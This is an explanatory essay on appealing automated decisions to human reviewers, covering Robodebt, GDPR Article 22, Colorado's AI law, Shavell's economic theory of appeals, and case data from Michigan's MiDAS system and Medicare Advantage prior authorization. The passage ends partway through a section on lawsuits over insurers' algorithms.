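# Appealing automated decisions to a human: costs, flooding and design

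## What is a human appeal against an automated decision, and why is it scarce?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Social media platforms use such software to remove posts and suspend accounts, lenders to reject loan applications, and welfare agencies to stop payments or reclaim money. An appeal is a request by the affected person that someone review the decision and change it if it is wrong. Some fields call this a dispute, a complaint or a request for review.

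Once the software is running, an additional decision costs almost nothing, but each appeal takes a person's working time, whether five minutes for a deleted photograph or several hours for a disputed benefit debt. Human review is scarce because of this difference, and would be scarce even if every appeal were honest and well written.

### One decision from start to finish

Public agencies have handled appeals against their officials' decisions for far longer than platforms have handled appeals against software. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) therefore uses Australian administrative law, which governs how agencies make decisions about individuals, as a model for appeals against algorithms. In this model, the person receives notice of the decision and of how to challenge it, can ask for reasons, appeals first to the agency and then to an outside body, and obtains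 a remedy if the decision was wrong.

For example, in the late 2010s the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Its software compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office, and where people had not supplied details of their pay, it spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. A woman might have earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. Averaging would give her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing, so the software would calculate that the agency had overpaid her.

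She learns of this from a letter. According to Lyons and colleagues, good practice in Australia is to warn people before an adverse decision and give them a chance to respond. After the decision, she can request a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings on the important facts, the evidence for them and the reasoning. A proper statement would show her that the agency had averaged her income, and she could respond with payslips.

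Her appeal normally goes first to internal review, in which the organisation that made the decision reconsiders it. If she loses there, she can seek external review by an independent body such as a tribunal. An Australian tribunal can ask whether the decision was right on the facts, the law and the policy, and can make a new one. A court only checks whether the agency decided lawfully, and if it didn't, the court can order it to decide again. She needs the debt cancelled and whatever she has already paid returned.

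Tribunal members began to set aside individual debts of this kind in 2017, but the scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not support such a debt. An appeal corrects one decision at a time. Lyons and colleagues argue more generally that individual challenges may leave a fault in the algorithm undiscovered, and that third-party audits may be better at finding it.

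In content moderation, the same steps take hours or days. For example, a classifier (software that sorts posts into permitted and forbidden) mistakes a breast-cancer awareness photograph for pornography and deletes it. The notice is a message in the app that names a rule. The internal reviewer is a moderator employed by the platform or a contractor, and in the European Union the user can then go to an independent dispute settlement body. The remedy is to restore the photograph and lift any penalty on the account, which helps less if the post was about an event that has passed.

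Credit refusals are more awkward to appeal, because two organisations share the decision. Suppose a lender's scoring model rejects a man because another man's unpaid loan appears in his file at a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing. In the United States, the lender must tell him the main reasons and name the bureau that supplied the report. He can then dispute the entry with the bureau, but correcting the file does not automatically reverse the lender's refusal, so he may have to apply again. If he still disagrees with the bureau, he can complain to a regulator or sue.

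Recourse, in the technical sense, is a person's ability to change a model's output by changing the inputs, for instance by paying down a credit card (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021, *Conceptualising Contestability*). It resembles an appeal but is much less useful to this man. Software can list changes to the inputs without a human reviewer, but the list assumes that the original decision was correct. The man has a stranger's debt in his file, so he has nothing to improve and needs someone to accept that the data are wrong.

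### Where the law gives a right to review

The best-known right is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which generally forbids decisions by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions where they are necessary for a contract or the person has consented. Under Article 22(3), the person can then obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A national law can also authorise such decisions, with its own safeguards. Lyons and colleagues report that the guidance on Article 22(3) points to internal review by the organisation that made the decision, but leaves open how to carry it out.

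Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states also objected. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, sets out a compromise that keeps the prohibition but clarifies that, under the exception for contracts, an automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. Lenders could then rely on the exception more easily, and more borrowers would depend on the right to contest for protection.

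The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that position in February. The existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of the GDPR's Article 22 with rules that allow most significant automated decisions and restrict mainly those that use sensitive data, such as health records. In exchange, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated when no human had meaningful involvement, so the rules still apply if an employee just clicks "approve" on every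 output. British law therefore relies more on appeals than the GDPR does, because it prevents fewer automated decisions beforehand.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to run a free internal system for complaints about decisions on posts and accounts. Users must have at least six months after a decision to complain, and these platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers dispute an entry in their credit file for free, and the credit bureau must normally investigate within 30 days.

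Welfare benefits have the oldest protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. But Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that US states using algorithms failed to notify people of decisions, explain them adequately or tell people how to appeal. Those people could sue to enforce their rights, but they may not have the money or time, or know what their rights are.

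The United States has no general right to a human reviewer, and the states are filling the gap unevenly. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that included a right to appeal, then replaced it before it took effect. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the governor signed the new statute on 14 May 2026. It covers "consequential decisions" about consumers that automated tools materially influence, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new statute recasts the right to appeal as a right to human review and gives more detail on what the review involves.

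Colorado requires a company to offer meaningful human review only so long as it is commercially reasonable, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out. The company therefore makes the initial judgement about whether it can afford the reviewers, and a consumer who disagrees cannot sue under the statute because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. California's privacy regulations let people opt out of some automated decisions in advance, but a business can often avoid offering the opt-out by providing an appeal to a human with authority to overturn the result. In Colorado, by contrast, the main rights arise after an adverse outcome (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

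### What makes a review real

A human review requires more than having a person look at the case. In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, European data protection authorities wrote that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person appealing has added. In practice, the reviewer therefore needs the file and enough time to read it.

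The Robodebt example shows why the power has to extend to the method. An official who could only check the software's sums would have found them correct, because 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000. The mistake was assuming that the woman had earned the same amount every fortnight. To catch it, the official needed her payslips, time to match them to the benefit periods, and permission to disregard the average. Running the same software again on the same data would have repeated the mistake. Lyons and colleagues raise this worry about any appeal that an algorithm decides.

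Sometimes only the software company can see how a decision was made. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a statistical system to rate its teachers and ended some contracts based on the scores. The company that designed the system treated its source code and methods as trade secrets. According to Lyons and colleagues, teachers and their union successfully argued in court that they could not meaningfully challenge the terminations without more information. But a reviewer does not always need to understand how a model works. If a man's credit file lists someone else's debt, the reviewer needs only the entry and proof of the man's identity to see the mistake.

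Internal reviewers also work for the organisation whose decision they are judging. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whom Lyons and colleagues quote, doubts that a company will provide adequate process and fair results when its interests diverge from its users'. External review partly addresses this concern but costs more per case.

### How many reviewers it takes

Three rates describe an appeals system. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal. The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the reviewer changes the original decision. The error rate is the share of all decisions, appealed or not, that are wrong.

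Organisations cannot work out their error rate from the number of appeals and overturned decisions alone. Suppose people appeal 100,000 of ten million adverse decisions and reviewers overturn 40,000 of them. The overturn rate is 40%. If the reviewers are right, at least 0.4% of the ten million decisions were wrong. The true figure could be far higher, because nobody has checked the other 9.9 million.

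The workload follows from a simple product:

hours of review = adverse decisions × appeal rate × hours per appeal

With ten million adverse decisions, an appeal rate of 1% and 20 minutes for each appeal, the reviewers need about 33,000 hours. A full-time reviewer who spends 1,600 hours a year on cases can decide 4,800 of them, so the organisation needs 21 reviewers. Because the factors multiply, modest changes in both add up quickly:

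| Appeal rate | Minutes per appeal | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 20 | 33,333 | 21 |
| 1% | 40 | 66,667 | 42 |
| 3% | 20 | 100,000 | 63 |
| 3% | 40 | 200,000 | 125 |

Even in the last row, only 3% of the people with an adverse decision appeal. The figures leave out supervisors, training and quality checks, and are based on appeals arriving evenly through the year. A software change that wrongly suspends thousands of accounts in one afternoon will bring many of the resulting appeals in the same week.

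An appeals system can fail because too few people with good cases use it. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation, and Lyons and colleagues report that 230 of them had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who chose not to appeal did not know how, and others expected no reply. It is unclear from the survey how many of the 245 had good cases, but neither reason depends on whether the decision was right. An organisation that hides its appeal form will have short queues and low costs, and its managers may mistake the lack of appeals for a sign that its decisions are accurate.

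A human appeal can also fail because more appeals arrive than the staff can read properly. If the organisation in the table has hired 21 reviewers and then receives 300,000 appeals in a year that need 40 minutes each, they can give each one less than seven minutes. If they spend the full 40 minutes, they will decide about 50,000 that year and leave about 250,000 people waiting.

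## When is a review worth what it costs?

An organisation that receives more appeals than its reviewers can read has to choose which ones they should read. Courts faced this problem long before platforms did, and much of the economic theory about it comes from Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard. He starts from the fact that people often have some idea whether a decision against them was wrong.

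### Why the affected person starts the review

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a legal system should pay for appeals when it could spend the money on better trials. Better trials add to the cost of every case, whereas an appeals court hears only the cases that disappointed parties bring. If most of those parties have suffered a real mistake, the court corrects many mistakes for little money. The losing party starts the appeal because a higher court that picked cases for itself wouldn't know which decisions were likely to be wrong.

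Suppose a platform's software suspends a million accounts a year and 20,000 of the suspensions are wrong. A careful human check costs $10 and is always correct. Checking every suspension would cost $10 million, or $500 for each mistake found. If the platform checks only the suspensions that users appeal, it will hear from perhaps half of the wrongly suspended users, along with 10,000 users who did break the rules. Checking these 20,000 appeals would cost $200,000, or $20 for each mistake found, but the 10,000 wrongly suspended users who didn't appeal would stay suspended.

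The saving also depends on how well users can tell whether the platform was right. If they had no idea, the 20,000 appeals would be a random sample of all suspensions and contain about 400 mistakes, and the cost would be back at $500 per mistake. A man with a stranger's loan in his credit file knows that the loan isn't his, but a man whom a lender rejects with only a score can't easily tell whether the decision was wrong. The woman in the Robodebt example knew her earnings but needed a statement of reasons to spot the mistake. Such a statement also saves reviewers work, because it helps people with good cases to recognise them, and some of the others may decide not to appeal.

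People also need a reason to act on what they know. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”*, gives the condition under which only people with good cases appeal:

expected gain if the decision was wrong > cost of appealing > expected gain if it was right

Suppose an account is worth $40 to its owner, and reviewers restore 90% of wrongly suspended accounts and 10% of rightly suspended ones. The expected gain from an appeal is then $36 for a wrongly suspended user and $4 for a rightly suspended one. If appealing takes $10 worth of effort, only wrongly suspended users will do it. If a chatbot writes the appeal and cuts the effort to $1, everyone will appeal unless the platform adds a fee. But a shop owner whose account is worth $2,000 would spend $10 on a 10% chance of getting it back even if she had broken the rules.

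The political scientist Edward Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process”*, argued that this sorting would undermine itself. If only people with good cases appealed, a judge wouldn't need to read the file, because the appeal alone would show that the trial court had made a mistake. A rational judge would grant every appeal, and people with bad cases would notice and start appealing too. Shavell had seen the problem and proposed that the rules of procedure forbid judges to draw this inference. Schwartz replied that the solution was "not subgame perfect", meaning that a judge deciding a case would have no reason to follow the rule.

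Shavell answered from legal practice, reporting that the teachers of civil procedure he asked agreed it would be unseemly for an appeals judge to cite the appeal itself as a reason for the judgment, and that doing so might be grounds for reversal. That is a good answer for judges, who have to give reasons, but a weaker one for a moderator who has a few minutes per case and doesn't have to explain much. If the moderator knows that most recent appeals failed, he may lean towards rejecting the next one, and nobody would be able to tell.

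Schwartz also objected that Shavell let people choose whether to appeal but treated the cases reaching the trial court as fixed. Better first decisions can change which cases arise. For instance, a platform that reliably caught fraudulent accounts would attract fewer fraudsters, and no appeals system can produce that benefit. The objection matters for software because an improvement to a model applies to every later decision at almost no extra cost per case. Shavell's argument is strongest where the first decision is already about as good as the available data allow and the person affected has the missing facts.

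### The threshold rule

A review is worthwhile when

chance of reversal × value of a reversal > cost of the review

*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2009) adds a cheaper step, discretionary review, in which the appeals court takes a preliminary look to decide whether to hear the full appeal. In the paper's example, a full appeal costs the two parties and the court $100,000 in total, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. Without the preliminary step, an appeal breaks even at a 40% chance of success, because 40% of $250,000 is $100,000.

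The preliminary review brings either bad news, which lowers the chance of reversal to 10%, or good news, which raises it to 90%. These two outcomes must average out to the chance the appellant started with. If q is that starting chance and g is the probability of good news, then

q = 0.9g + 0.1(1 − g), so g = (q − 0.1) / 0.8

If the preliminary review brings good news, a full appeal yields 90% of $250,000 and costs $100,000, for a net gain of $125,000. After bad news, a full appeal would yield only $25,000 for the same cost, so the court should end the case. If g is the probability of good news, the preliminary review is worth $125,000 × g minus its $20,000 cost. It breaks even when g is 0.16, which makes q 22.8%.

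At high chances of success, the court should skip the preliminary step. Going straight to a full appeal is worth $250,000 × q − $100,000, and the two routes are equally good when

250,000q − 100,000 = 125,000 × (q − 0.1) / 0.8 − 20,000

The solution is 68.67%. Both cut-offs match Shavell's rounded figures of 23% and 69%. The net values at four starting chances show the pattern:

| Chance of reversal | Straight to full appeal | Preliminary review first | Best choice |
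|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 15% | −$62,500 | −$12,188 | No review |
| 30% | −$25,000 | $11,250 | Preliminary review |
| 50% | $25,000 | $42,500 | Preliminary review |
| 80% | $100,000 | $89,375 | Full appeal |

The middle range grows if the full appeal can reuse work from the preliminary one. Shavell finds that the range runs from 21% to 83% when $15,000 of the $20,000 carries over. If all of it carries over, starting with the preliminary review is never worse than going straight to the full appeal. Nearly all of the work carries over when a moderator opens a file and keeps reading only if the case looks promising.

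Shavell wants appellants to choose between a full review and a cheaper first look, because the court knows nothing about a case until someone examines it. According to the journal version of his *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (2010), about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, and many of these appellants might have preferred the cheaper first look. He found no legal system that offered both.

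The same method works for smaller decisions. Imagine that a full review of a suspended personal account costs $10, of which $8 is the moderator's time and $2 the user's. A first look costs $1, and restoring a wrongly suspended account is worth $40. For a stopped benefit, imagine a $600 hearing, a $60 check of the file and a reversal worth $4,800, which is a year of payments at $400 a month. If the first look again revises the chance to 10% or 90%, the cut-offs are:

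| Case | First look worthwhile from | Straight to full review from |
|---|---:|---:|
| Court appeal | 23% | 69% |
| Suspended personal account | 13% | 77% |
| Stopped benefit | 11% | 50% |

A first look helps only if its result could lead the moderator to skip the $10 review. If the account belongs to the shop owner and is worth $2,000, no result would justify skipping it. Even after an unfavorable first look, a 10% chance of saving the account is worth $200, which is more than the review costs.

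The value of a reversal is the hardest number to set. Restoring a benefit moves $4,800 from the government to the claimant, which is no net gain in dollars. The value therefore has to include the good of paying the person the law entitles, and the rent arrears and debts she avoids. Shavell assumes that a reversal has a positive social value, but anyone who applies his rule to benefits has to choose the figure, and a low one will make most reviews look wasteful.

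Following the rule also means dropping some appeals that would have succeeded. If the agency drops every benefit appeal that gets an unfavourable first look, one in ten of those claimants would have won at a hearing. Rights to review, such as those in the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, don't depend on the chance of winning, so an organisation that must hear everyone can use the calculation only to decide how much time to give each case.

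### What the appellant doesn't pay for

An appellant compares his own cost with his own gain. In the court example, Shavell supposes that the appellant pays $40,000 of the $100,000 cost, while his opponent and the court pay $30,000 each. If winning is worth $250,000 to him, he will appeal whenever his chance of winning is above 16%, although society gains only when that chance is above 40%.

With the suspended account, the user puts in $2 worth of effort for a possible gain of $40, so he appeals if his chance of success is above 5%. Society's cut-off is 25%. If an AI tool reduces his effort to 20 cents' worth, his cut-off falls to 0.5%, but society's falls only to 20.5%, because the moderator still needs the same time. Many users whose suspensions were correct probably have a chance between 0.5% and 5%, and they now have a reason to appeal.

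Winning can also be worth more or less to the appellant than to everyone else. A spammer may gain a lot from getting his account back, while everyone else loses. But a reversal can also clarify the law or lead judges to decide more carefully, and the appellant gets no reward for either. The woman with the Robodebt letter would have appealed to get her own debt cancelled. A ruling against income averaging would have been worth far more to the other people with such debts, but she had no financial reason to spend extra time getting one.

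In principle, Shavell would charge appellants for the costs they impose on others and reward them for the benefits. If a reversal is worth $100,000 to the appellant and $150,000 to society, the state would pay the appellant $50,000 for winning. Shavell concedes that the state would struggle to estimate such values, and that large fees conflict with the view that fairness requires everyone to have access to an appeal.

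Reviewers have skewed incentives too. Shavell notes that an appeals court may turn down too many cases if it puts too much weight on its own time. The problem is worse when a platform reviews its own decisions, because it pays the moderator's $8 but doesn't bear the user's loss. If the account brings in $16 of advertising revenue, the platform profits from a review only when the chance of reversal is above 50%, twice society's cut-off. Users may therefore send too many appeals while the platform reads too few of them properly.

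### Appeals as a threat

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that appeals can prevent mistakes as well as correct them, because officials who expect an appeal will decide more carefully.

Suppose the law entitles a claimant to a $500 grant, but the official would rather pay $300. Appealing costs the claimant $50, and the reviewers always award the right amount. She will appeal any award below $450, so an official who wants to avoid an appeal pays her $450. If appealing costs only $10, he pays $490. In both cases, the appeals system improves the decision without hearing a case. In practice, officials can't predict exactly who will appeal, so some appeals do occur. Officials then decide more accurately if a reversal hurts them more, for example by costing them a pay rise.

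The threat of an appeal can affect only the people who choose the software, set its thresholds and pay for the reviewers, not the software itself. They will respond if overturned decisions lose them money or embarrass them, but they could make appealing harder instead of making decisions more accurate. In the grant example, an agency that raised the claimant's cost of appealing from $50 to $150 could pay her $350 without provoking an appeal. Managers who control both the software and the appeal form can choose whichever change is cheaper.

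When only one side can appeal, the threat of appeal also pushes decisions only in that side's favor. Shavell gives the example of Social Security claims in the United States, where a claimant will challenge an award that is too low but never one that is too high. Similarly, if only people whose posts are removed can appeal, a platform could reduce appeals by removing fewer harmful posts. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this by also allowing people who reported a post to complain.

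Random checks would also cover mistakes in people's favour. Shavell objects that someone has to pay for these checks even when the decisions were right, whereas appeals are "monitoring from below by an informed party". He lists three conditions for such monitoring to work outside the courts: there must be somebody who can see what the decision-maker did, has a reason to report it and can report it credibly. A claimant with payslips may meet all three, but a user told only that his account broke "community standards" has a reason to complain and little evidence to offer.

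The threat complicates the threshold rule, because refusing weak appeals can make first decisions worse. In one of Shavell's numerical examples, the correct decision is 10 and the official would prefer 2. If the reviewers must hear every appeal, he chooses 8. If they may refuse appeals that cost more than they gain, he knows he can move further from the correct decision and chooses 6.54. Each refusal saves money on that case, but society ends up worse off. An organisation that screens out small appeals could have the same problem if its managers learn which mistakes will never reach a reviewer.

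### The constitutional version

American courts weigh similar quantities when they decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. In the leading case, a man named Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He could have a hearing afterwards, but he argued that he was entitled to one before the payments stopped, as welfare recipients were under *Goldberg v. Kelly*.

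In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the Supreme Court that judges should consider three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost. As a formula, an extra safeguard is worth having when the harm of a mistake, multiplied by how much the safeguard reduces the risk of that mistake, exceeds the safeguard's cost. Powell did not treat the test as pure arithmetic, and he wrote that financial cost alone should not decide whether a safeguard is required.

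Eldridge lost, even though a hearing took 10 to 11 months to produce a decision and Powell accepted that the total wait after payments ended, over a year, could cause significant hardship. But disability benefits did not depend on financial need, a claimant who won would receive back pay, and the decision usually turned on medical reports that a hearing would do little to clarify. If payments continued until the hearing, most people would ask for one. Powell added that the cost of protecting people who were probably undeserving might "come out of the pockets of the deserving", since welfare budgets are limited.

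Shavell uses the individual appellant's chance of success, whereas Powell wrote that procedural rules should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". This difference matters in the disability figures, where reviewers reversed 58.6% of the reconsidered decisions that people appealed further, but those reversals amounted to only 3.3% of all benefit denials. The higher figure is the better guide to a hearing's value if only people with good grounds ask for one. If nearly everyone asks because payments continue in the meantime, a typical hearing will be much less likely to end in a reversal.

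In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, Judge Richard Posner (1997) applied the test using numbers. Chicago issued four million parking tickets a year, and drivers contested about 67,000 of them in person. The plaintiffs wanted the police officer who wrote the ticket to attend the hearing. Posner guessed that this would double the number of hearings, that officers would attend half of them, and that each appearance would take two hours. The city would then lose 134,000 police hours a year, the work of 67 full-time officers. He also assumed that an officer's presence would cut the risk of a wrong finding from 5% to 2.5%. With an average fine of $55, each two-hour appearance would save a driver $1.38 on average.

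Posner rejected the drivers' claim, but he gave the city no credit for letting them appeal to a court, which he called "an illusory remedy". Filing cost $200, and the largest possible fine was $100, so even a driver who was certain to win would lose money.

His error rates were guesses, and he admitted that the calculations were inexact. People who challenge a procedure often have no better estimates, because the agency holds the data. Parkin (2019) argues in *Dialogic Due Process* that the *Mathews* test created significant evidentiary hurdles for plaintiffs and that courts have become less and less interested in ordering new safeguards.

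### When one mistake affects thousands of people

Posner valued each hearing by the fine in that case. This makes sense if an officer misread one sign, but a fault in software may affect everyone in the same situation. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that this makes the *Mathews* test badly suited to automated systems. Working out how a system reached its decisions has a high fixed cost, while the benefit adds up across the many wrong decisions that share the same logic.

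Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find out why a program stopped a woman's benefit. Her reversal is worth $4,800, so the investigation fails the threshold rule even if she is certain to win. For a fault that many people share, the rule becomes

chance that the fault exists × number of people affected × value of each correction > cost of finding it

If the fault would affect 2,000 people, the corrections would be worth $9.6 million in total, and the investigation pays off even if there is only a 1% chance that the fault exists. At a 10% chance, it pays off if at least 105 people would be affected. The woman still has no financial reason to hire the expert, and a reviewer with a budget of $600 for her case can't hire one either. Someone has to notice that similar appeals are arriving and pay for the investigation from a separate budget.

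The larger benefit also depends on the agency correcting the other cases. The early tribunal rulings on Robodebt did not stop the income averaging, so each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. Once an agency knows about a fault, it would do better to search its records for everyone affected than to wait for 2,000 appeals at $600 each.

Citron also observes that hearing officers tend to presume that a computer system is infallible. This is a problem for the threshold rule, which uses the chance of reversal to stand for the chance of a mistake. If reviewers defer to the software, even people with good cases will have a low chance of winning. A manager who applies the rule to past results would then conclude that reviews are a waste of money and cut them further.

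Records can reveal mistakes that neither appellants nor reviewers catch. For IRRPP's *The Cost of Erroneous Parking Tickets*, researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago examined nearly 3.6 million tickets that the city issued between 2012 and 2018. They focused on seven types of violation that depend on place, time or weather, and checked the tickets against other city records. In 13.2% of cases, the restriction had not applied when the driver got the ticket. The researchers found these mistakes without waiting for any driver to appeal. Their figure doesn't directly test Posner's 5%, which was his guess about wrong findings after a hearing.

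## Who appeals, and what does the overturn rate show?

People with good cases are usually more likely to appeal, so a high overturn rate doesn't mean an organisation gets most of its decisions wrong.

Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 requests in a year and 10% of the refusals are wrong. Appeals come from 800 of the 10,000 people it wrongly refused (8%) and 450 of the 90,000 it rightly refused (0.5%). If the reviewers always reach the right answer, they overturn 800 of the 1,250 decisions, or 64%. That overturn rate is more than six times the error rate, but the appeals correct only 8% of the mistakes, and 9,200 people still don't get what the insurer owed them.

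Other error rates could produce exactly the same 1,250 appeals and 800 reversals:

| Error rate | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Overturn rate | Mistakes corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 40% | 0.46% | 64% | 40% |
| 10% | 8% | 0.5% | 64% | 8% |
| 40% | 2% | 0.75% | 64% | 2% |

The insurer's appeal records would look identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone has to check refusals that nobody appealed.

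A change in the overturn rate can mislead too. Suppose the insurer with the 10% error rate writes clearer letters, and 16% of the wrongly refused and 2% of the rightly refused now appeal. The reviewers receive 1,600 good appeals and 1,800 bad ones, so the overturn rate falls to 47%. The first decisions are as bad as before, and the appeals now correct twice as many mistakes, but a manager who saw only the lower overturn rate might think the first decisions had improved.

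### Michigan's unemployment fraud cases

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. Until August 2015, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without an employee looking at the case. The penalties were severe. FOX 17 (2015), a local television station, interviewed a woman who had received $6,800 in benefits and then got a bill for about $27,000.

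After an outcry, the state went back over the fraud findings, including those that people had never appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 unappealed cases:

| How the agency had decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

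Together that is about 44,000 reversals, or 70%, the figure in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). People often quote 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported when the state had reviewed only 22,427 cases.

Appeals had settled 4,955 cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. If that held for all 4,955, appeals had removed about 4,600 fraud findings, while 44,000 other people had to wait for the state to review their cases. The overturn rate was a good warning in Michigan because most of the unappealed findings were also wrong, though nobody could have known that from the appeals alone.

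"Wrong" here means only that people did not deserve the penalty. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

The 44% is perhaps the more troubling figure, since an investigator had been involved in those cases. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains many of these mistakes. By May 2017, reviewers had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 investigator cases checked. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a three-month quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks for which she claimed benefits. This is the same mistake as in Robodebt, and an investigator who accepted the averaging would have repeated it. In another 7.5%, the missing information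 had reached the agency after the decision and was in the file.

These numbers don't measure how much the investigators helped. The agency didn't assign them cases at random, so their cases may have been easier or harder than the ones the software decided alone. The agency also reversed some cases for lack of proof. The US Department of Labor had forbidden the averaging, and the agency reversed any case that relied on it unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many didn't.

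### Why appeals didn't stop Robodebt

In 2020 the Australian government announced that it would refund about 470,000 Robodebt debts. Most of the people affected had never brought a case to a tribunal. They had to disprove the debts themselves, often with payslips from several years earlier, and the letters did not make clear that the debts were based on averaged income. Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to concede in 2019, found out about her debt when the government took her tax refund, because its letters had gone to an old address.

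The early tribunal rulings also stayed out of public view. Terry Carney, a tribunal member who set aside several of these debts in 2017, later pointed out that the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The agency could have appealed to the second level, where a decision would have been public, but it did not. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019. The agency then recalculated it to zero, so she no longer had a debt to dispute.

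An organisation can therefore keep its weakest cases away from a public ruling by giving in early. Each person gets a fair result, but the next person with the same problem learns nothing from it. If published statistics leave out these concessions, the overturn rate will also make the organisation's decisions look better than they were.

### Medicare Advantage refusals

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's own Medicare coverage. For many treatments, a doctor must ask the insurer for approval beforehand. The latest full count of appeals, for 2024, is in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. That year, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed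 11.5% of the refusals and at least partly won 80.7% of those appeals.

Appeals therefore changed about 9% of the refusals, and about 3.6 million refusals were not appealed. The data don't separate refusals by software from refusals by people. The appeal rate has risen from 7.5% in 2019, but it is still low for decisions that can delay chemotherapy or a stay in a nursing facility.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the 2025 overturn rate at 67%. The apparent fall from earlier figures may not be real, because the new figure covers only the six largest insurers, leaves out urgent requests and is weighted by each insurer's enrollment. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so no appeal rate is available. An insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

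Many of these reversals may come from missing paperwork. If a doctor forgets to attach a scan and later sends it with the appeal, the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable given the information it had. The patient still had to wait for care she needed, so the process failed her even if the person who refused the request made no mistake.

The rules for reviewing appeals also affect the overturn rate, because stricter review can raise it without any change in the first decisions. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF notes that federal inspectors have suggested this encourages insurers to look carefully the first time someone appeals. Two other kinds of private plan lack the automatic step, and their overturn rates in 2025 were lower, at 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people with low incomes,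 and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Their patients and treatments differ too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Appeal rates and overturn rates do not reliably predict each other. If people appealed only their strongest cases, a low appeal rate would go with a high overturn rate. The government's own Medicare programme fits that pattern. In 2022, people appealed 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of the time, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. Among private insurers in 2024, however, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6%, and the lowest overturn rate, at 51%.

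### The lawsuits over insurers' algorithms

Three large American insurers face lawsuits over software that allegedly refuses care. Two of the cases concern nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with a database of earlier patients. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the 90% "error rate" often given in news reports comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth and is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

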